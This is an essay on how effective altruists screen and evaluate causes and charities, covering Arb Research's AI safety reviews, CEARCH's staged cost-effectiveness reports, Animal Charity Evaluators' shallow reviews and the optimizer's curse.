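Two years later, longtermism still had no equivalent of GiveWell. In July 2023, *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?* (Eevee, 2023) asked why donors had to rely on funds that made grants and said "just trust us." Gooen answered that GiveWell serves many small donors, whereas a few large funders supplied most of longtermism's money. For years they had enough to fund most of what looked good, so a ranking would have changed little. He also thought that people in a friendly field were reluctant to criticize each other, and that few capable researchers wanted the job.

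Larks, whose reviews Sempere had used to narrow his own list, described the work as huge and "somewhat painful," with little evidence of how many people it helped. Some donors did say they had benefited, sometimes years later. Sempere thought the community should have invested more in evaluation seven years earlier.

The hardest disagreement was about whether evaluators can get feedback on a project's effects. A commenter called CEvans argued that nobody can observe how much a project has reduced the risk of extinction, so any evaluation depends on the evaluator's worldview. Jeff Kaufman, who worked on detecting pandemics early, replied that people can measure earlier steps. For example, his team could test how well it identified viruses in genetic data. CEvans accepted this but pointed out that estimating how much better detection lowers the risk of catastrophe requires further guesses,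 such as how likely the next great pandemic is to come from a known virus.

Thomas Larsen, a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, thought rough numbers could still help. He used a "microdoom," a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of an AI catastrophe. For a campaign to regulate the training of advanced AI, he guessed a 4% chance of success and a 1% reduction in risk if it succeeded:

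0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0004, or 400 microdooms

For a year of work by a researcher from MATS, an AI safety training program, he assumed that 3,000 person-years of research had solved 1% of the alignment problem, and that solving all of it was half of what humanity needed:

0.5 × 0.01 ÷ 3,000 ≈ 0.0000017, or about 1.7 microdooms

Larsen called both estimates terrible but better than nothing. He suggested that a bad law might raise the risk by 5% instead of lowering it by 1%, which would turn the gain of 400 microdooms into a loss of 2,000. A common unit makes such estimates easy to compare, but changing one guess can turn a gain into a loss. CEvans thought the numbers could help a grantmaker clarify their own thinking but might mislead a donor who knew less about the field.

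Founders Pledge, which advises donors, was already doing some evaluation. It recommended the Nuclear Threat Initiative's biosecurity work and had studied climate and nuclear risk. Tom Barnes, who worked there, said its longtermist method fell somewhere between rules of thumb and GiveWell's cost-effectiveness models.

### Arb Research's reviews of AI safety

A quick look at a research field can be useful without ranking anything. Arb Research, a research consultancy, has published an annual survey of technical AI safety since 2023. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is based on about two hours of work per entry and is meant to help new researchers find their way around the field and help others find the right person to ask.

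Each entry covers a research agenda, meaning a group of projects with similar methods, aims or leaders. It gives a short description, a theory of how the work could help, some names, an estimate of how many people are involved and a list of papers or posts. Many entries also list funders and published criticism. The team divided about 70 agendas among its members.

The authors searched a year of research papers, forum posts, link collections and Twitter. According to *Methodology*, a page on the review's website, about 700 of the more than 2,000 links from the raw search were included. The final review had about 800 links, compared with about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. The authors estimate that the field grows around 20% a year, which would have raised the count from 300 to only about 360. Most of the increase must have come from searching more thoroughly or covering more, so the link counts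 are a poor measure of how fast the field is growing.

The search also favored work that was already easy to describe in a paper. The authors tried to include early and obscure ideas but said they mostly failed, and they warned against treating an omission as strong evidence that a paper or researcher was irrelevant. Ten friends reviewed the roughly 80-page draft, and the authors then asked 50 technical researchers to quickly check the parts they knew best.

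The team used language models to collect links, extract details such as titles, filter and sort the results, and help with formatting. It said it gave the models one simple task at a time and watched the results closely. The models systematically missed relevant work, so the team went through the filtered links by hand. It also tried having AI reorganize the categories, but the results "weren't very good."

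These checks missed errors in the entry on AE Studio, a company that looks for neglected approaches to AI safety. A commenter who identified three of the listed papers as their group's work found that all three titles were invented, although the links led to real papers. The entry also cited a critique that did not seem to exist, with a web address that looked like an unfilled template. The commenter suspected a language model and did not know how many other entries had the same problem.

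Another reader asked how much AI had helped with the writing. The authors replied that they had written the review entirely themselves and referred the reader to their notes on how they used language models. The wrong titles could have come from the automated extraction of paper details, but that would not easily explain the invented critique, since there was no real document to extract it from. Opening the four links would have exposed all four errors and taken a few minutes of the two hours allotted to the entry.

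The version on the review's website, *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, now gives the three real titles and lists no critique. The 2025 review covers work up to November 30, 2025, so a 2026 edition would be due in December 2026 on the same schedule. The authors have considered replacing the annual review with one they update continuously.

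## What sorting research by depth does to priorities

When researchers use a quick look to decide which causes or organizations to study further, their errors are hard to find because few people recheck the rejected ones. A wrong title in a survey is easier to catch, since a reader can correct it by opening the link. Two groups in effective altruism have published their sorting rules in enough detail to show how this works in practice.

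### Two sorting rules

CEARCH, the research group that made the 2022 estimate for asteroids, searches for causes better than the ones effective altruists already fund. Its founder, Joel Tan, thought global health, animal welfare and AI risk had become the movement's main causes through historical accident. Tan (2022) describes the group's procedure in *Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH)*. Every cause gets one week of desk research. If it looks at least ten times as cost-effective as a GiveWell top charity, it gets two more weeks, with expert interviews. If it still meets that threshold, it gets another four weeks, which may include commissioned surveys and models.

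Tan had hoped that a day per cause would be enough for the first stage, but it was too short to build an estimate, check it and write it up. Even a week leaves no time to interview experts. A commenter, David Mears, worked out that at this pace CEARCH would need 20 researchers to cover 1,000 causes in a year.

Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends charities that help animals, uses shallow evaluations to sort organizations. Its *Our Thinking About the Process Leading to Our December 2014 Recommendations* reports that staff attempted shallow evaluations of 29 new organizations and repeated one from an earlier round. They could not finish 7 of the 30 because basic financial information was missing. They wrote shallow reviews of 17, including the repeat, and gave medium-depth evaluations to the 6 they thought most likely to earn a recommendation.

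### What screening gains

An example with invented numbers shows why a funder might sort causes this way. The funder has 4,000 hours and a list of 100 causes. A long study takes 500 hours and reveals a cause's exact value. A shallow study takes 20 hours and gives that value plus a random error. The funder could pick 8 causes at random and do a long study of each. Or it could do shallow studies of all 100, which takes 2,000 hours, and spend the other 2,000 on long studies of the 4 that scored highest.

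If the true values follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the errors in the shallow scores have the same standard deviation, the best cause the funder finds is worth about 1.4 on average without screening and about 2.2 with it. Although the scores are noisy, the four finalists chosen with them are much better than four random causes.

Screening still helps when the errors are much larger than these. It stops helping only when the errors are about five times as widely spread as the true values. The finalists are then only slightly better than average, and the funder does just as well by studying eight causes chosen at random.

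Real funders don't pick at random, so the gain also depends on how good their first guesses are. Before studying his first three causes, Tan expected fungal disease to look best, then nuclear war, then asteroids. His estimates put asteroids first, followed by fungal disease at 1.7 times the cost-effectiveness of a GiveWell top charity and nuclear disarmament at 0.39 times. Tan counted this as modest evidence against choosing causes by intuition. But each estimate came from a week's work, so his original ranking may have been right.

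### The optimizer's curse

In the same example, the highest shallow score averages about 3.5, but the cause with that score is worth only about 1.8 on average. A cause is more likely to come first if the error in its score is in its favor. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if no individual estimate is biased.

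The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces their simplest case, in which three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, and with 100 such options it would average about 2.5.

The statistician Andrew Gelman studied a version of the problem with two colleagues at about the same time. In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), he explained that the optimizer expects too much from a choice that isn't necessarily bad. The top scorer in the example is still the best bet, but the funder should expect only about 1.8 from it.

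Smith and Winkler's correction is to move every estimate toward what one would have expected before the study, and to move the less reliable estimates further. When values and errors both follow bell curves, the formula is:

corrected estimate = average + w × (score − average)

w = spread² ÷ (spread² + error²)

Here "spread" is the standard deviation of the true values, and "error" is the standard deviation of the errors. In the example both are 1, so w is one half, and a score of 3.5 shrinks to about 1.8.

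The correction can also change the ranking if some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose a speculative cause scores 4 with an error of 2, while a better-understood one scores 2 with an error of 1. The correction reduces the first score to 0.8 and the second to 1.0, so the better-understood cause is the better choice. Muehlhauser (2011), in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, called the solution "rather straightforward."

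### How CEARCH's estimates changed

CEARCH took two health causes through all three stages. For hypertension, it studied campaigns for taxes and rules that reduce salt in food. For type 2 diabetes, it studied campaigns for taxes on sugary drinks, along with other sugar policies at the intermediate stage. The table gives the years of healthy life that each $100,000 would save, with the approximate multiple of a GiveWell top charity in brackets.

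| Stage | Hypertension | Type 2 diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 190,927 (300 times) | 634,277 (1,000 times) |
| Intermediate | 49,419 (80 times) | 11,036 (20 times) |
| Deep, as updated in 2025 | 23,168 (30 times) | 40,422 (50 times) |

The hypertension estimate fell by a factor of about eight in all. The first diabetes estimate, in Tan's *Shallow Report on Diabetes Mellitus Type 2* (2023), fell by a factor of 57 and then more than tripled.

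The optimizer's curse probably explains some of the decline, but the changes listed in CEARCH's intermediate report on hypertension suggest other causes too. The biggest may have been cost. At the shallow stage, Tan assumed that a campaign would succeed or give up after one year, and he later changed this to three. CEARCH also began to account for governments that would have acted anyway, and it cut the chance of a successful campaign from about 13% to 3%. Leaving out costs and obstacles makes an estimate too high, so a one-week study can be too optimistic even about a cause picked at random.

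Further research did not always lower the figures. The intermediate hypertension report and Tan's *Intermediate Report on Diabetes Mellitus Type 2* (2023) both predicted that deeper research would "almost certainly" reduce the headline estimate. The estimate fell for hypertension but not for diabetes. Tan's *Deep Report on Hypertension* (2023) raised the chance of a successful campaign back up to 9%.

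The long studies also contained errors, unlike the exact ones in the example. For Tan's *Deep Report on Diabetes* (2023), CEARCH ran a small survey, mostly of forum users, on how much people would mind losing sugary drinks. A commenter, Daniel Filan, noticed that the report compared this loss with the whole burden of diabetes instead of the small part a tax would prevent. Tan agreed that this was almost certainly a mistake.

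Filan roughly estimated that under a total ban, each person would lose 0.001 years of healthy life annually and gain only 0.0006. Tan replied that this left out the heart-health and economic benefits, and that a tax restricts freedom less than a ban. The report's current version puts the loss at 0.4% of the health benefit.

### Can a formula correct the estimates?

Christian Smith spent about two and a half years at GiveWell, mostly managing its main cost-effectiveness analyses. In Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), he argued that the correction is unworkable for most of the choices effective altruists face. It needs records of what evaluators predicted and what then happened. Few charities have such records, and nobody has had the chance to collect them for a new cause. The "wrong-way reduction" of the title, a term from the writer David Chapman, is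 a simple answer to a hard problem, where the answer depends on something people don't have.

Karnofsky had suggested relying on intuition where data are missing. Smith took intuitions seriously but doubted that they amount to a set of probabilities. For example, he tried to estimate the odds that someone would develop whole-brain emulation, a working computer copy of a brain, in his lifetime. He started at 1 in 10,000, changed his estimate to 1 in 100, and compromised on 1 in 1,000.

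The formula is sensitive to this kind of guess. If the funder in the example thinks the errors are half as widely spread as the true values, it will shrink a score of 3.5 to 2.8. If it thinks they are twice as widely spread, it will shrink the same score to 0.7.

Smith preferred to look for options that seem good under several different models, and to consult experts who think differently. He also wanted donors to fund some projects whose results they could observe soon, so they could learn how far to trust the models.

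In the forum discussion of *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, one commenter replied that donors mainly need to know which option is best, and that the optimizer's curse doesn't change how options rank unless some are better understood than others. A prior guess may be hard to defend, but attacking it is just as hard. Smith's alternative has a similar problem, because some options will look good under several models by luck.

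Smith replied that highly uncertain projects aren't all equally uncertain, and that donors often can't tell which estimates are less reliable. When another commenter asked for an example of the community going wrong, he named deworming in places where most infections are light. The case for it relied on extrapolating from a study in an area with much heavier infections. He thought a donor who surveyed experts would have chosen another health program.

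The commenter's point about order holds when a funder has spent a week on each cause and has similarly limited knowledge of them all. The funder can then send the top-scoring causes to the next stage without correcting their scores. Smith's objection matters more when a donor compares a shallow estimate with a deep one. CEARCH's two causes ended up at about one eighth and one sixteenth of their shallow estimates, but two cases are too few to set a standard discount.

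### What an early rejection means

CEARCH estimated that asteroid defense was more cost-effective than GiveWell's top charities, but Tan said CEARCH was unlikely to spend more time on it because it was not ten times as cost-effective. That decision means the findings from a week of research did not justify two more weeks. A donor choosing between asteroid defense and a GiveWell charity would need a different comparison.

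In the worked example, the best cause does not reach the final four about half the time. The loss is usually small, since the best of 100 causes is worth about 2.5 on average and the best one the funder finds is worth 2.2. But the loss could be much larger in practice. Tan mentioned that the cost-effectiveness of global health programs varies by a factor of about 10,000. If each unit in the example stood for a tenfold difference, a gap of 0.3 would mean losing about half the value.

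A cause can also fail because the investigator picked the wrong intervention. Tan said that at the shallow stage he looks briefly at the available interventions and chooses whichever seems most effective on the surface. His estimate for nuclear war, based on lobbying for complete disarmament, was 248 years of healthy life per $100,000. The later *Shallow Report on Nuclear War (Arsenal Limitation)* considered lobbying for smaller arsenals and estimated 3,341,695 years, or about 5,000 times the figure for a GiveWell top charity. The report expressed low confidence in its findings, and CEARCH now treats the estimate as out of date. Still, the choice between these two interventions would have determined whether nuclear war was rejected as a cause or made a top priority.

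Tan defends the bar by arguing that shallow research tends to overestimate causes, so a cause that looks weak early on is unlikely to turn out well. The drop in the hypertension estimate is weak evidence about the causes CEARCH rejected, though it seems to support him. In the worked example, shallow scores are right on average across all 100 causes, but on average they are too high for the four finalists and slightly too low for the other 96. A funder that restudies only its finalists will therefore see estimates fall even if its shallow research has no general bias. The costs CEARCH left out are better evidence for Tan's view, because he could have left out similar costs for any cause.

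The same selection affects which causes get long reports. Hypertension has one because it did well in a week of research, so the report's length is not a separate reason to prefer hypertension to asteroids. A funder can even publish its report after prioritizing the cause, as Open Philanthropy did with AI risk.

### Errors that quick looks share

When several people assess the same cause, their independent errors partly cancel out. If each reviewer's errors are independent and have a variance of 1, the average of ten reviewers' estimates has an error variance of 0.1. But if half of each reviewer's variance comes from a bias they all share, ten reviewers reduce it only to 0.55, and adding more can't bring it below 0.5. A shared bias doesn't affect the ranking if it raises every estimate equally, but it changes which causes or organizations advance if it favors a certain kind.

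Animal Charity Evaluators' first two rounds favored organizations that were easy to read about. In the first, which ended in May 2014, it reviewed 29 groups based or working mainly in the United States. Staff used only public information, partly to save the groups time. The groups that advanced generally had paid staff and informative, up-to-date websites. Staff thought some other approaches, including new technology, might have high returns, but they found no groups pursuing them that looked promising and could be understood well enough in the time available.

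For the December round, staff looked abroad but considered only groups with reasonably detailed websites in English. They wrote to 11 groups whose finances they could not find, and only 4 sent enough information to continue. In some countries, animal advocacy groups cannot register as nonprofits, and staff often could not find out where, or whether, nonprofits published their accounts. A group could therefore drop out because of its country's laws, regardless of how much it helped animals.

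In the first round, staff divided the work by question, so that one person judged the same issue for every group. This kept a harsh reviewer from being harsh only on certain groups, but one person's odd view of an issue could affect all 29 evaluations.

Animal Charity Evaluators asks each group for permission to publish its review, so the published reviews are an even smaller selection. In December, 11 of the 17 groups with shallow reviews agreed, as did 4 of the 6 with new medium-depth reviews. Some of the others never replied.

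### Ways to check the sorting

The simplest remedy is a clear label. Tan's *Shallow Report on Hypertension* (2022) warned that further research might lower its estimate by one or two orders of magnitude, and the estimate eventually fell by about one, so the warning gave readers a reasonable idea of where it would end up. Labels help less with rejected causes, because someone still has to look at them again.

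In December 2014, Animal Charity Evaluators evaluated a few groups that it had passed over before May because of the focus of their programs. It also chose some groups whose work was very different from that of its top charities, in case they turned out to be dramatically better. None seemed much more effective, but staff thought they had learned more about animal advocacy than they would have from groups similar to the top charities. However, the biases that affected the original rejections may also affect which groups people choose to revisit.

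Choosing some rejects at random for long study would avoid this. A commenter on Smith's post pointed out that the optimizer's curse would not apply to a group that picked projects at random before estimating their value. Long studies of random rejects would also show how far off shallow estimates usually are, which is part of the input to the correction formula. They would not provide everything Smith asked for, because even a long study only estimates what a program will achieve.

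Random checks take a lot of time, though. If 1 in 20 rejected causes deserved a long study, ten random checks would find none of them about 60% of the time. In the worked example, those ten checks would take 5,000 hours, more than the funder's whole budget. A large funder might still check one or two a year, or use shorter studies.

Reviewers from different organizations can catch errors that colleagues share. GiveWell published its own report on reducing salt in July 2025, with a preliminary estimate of $855 per death averted in China and India. Tan calculated that this was about 5 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's existing top charities, compared with CEARCH's estimate of 30 times. The two groups did not study exactly the same programs, so the gap doesn't directly measure CEARCH's error. GiveWell has since given $700,000 to the nonprofit Resolve to Save Lives for its salt work in China.
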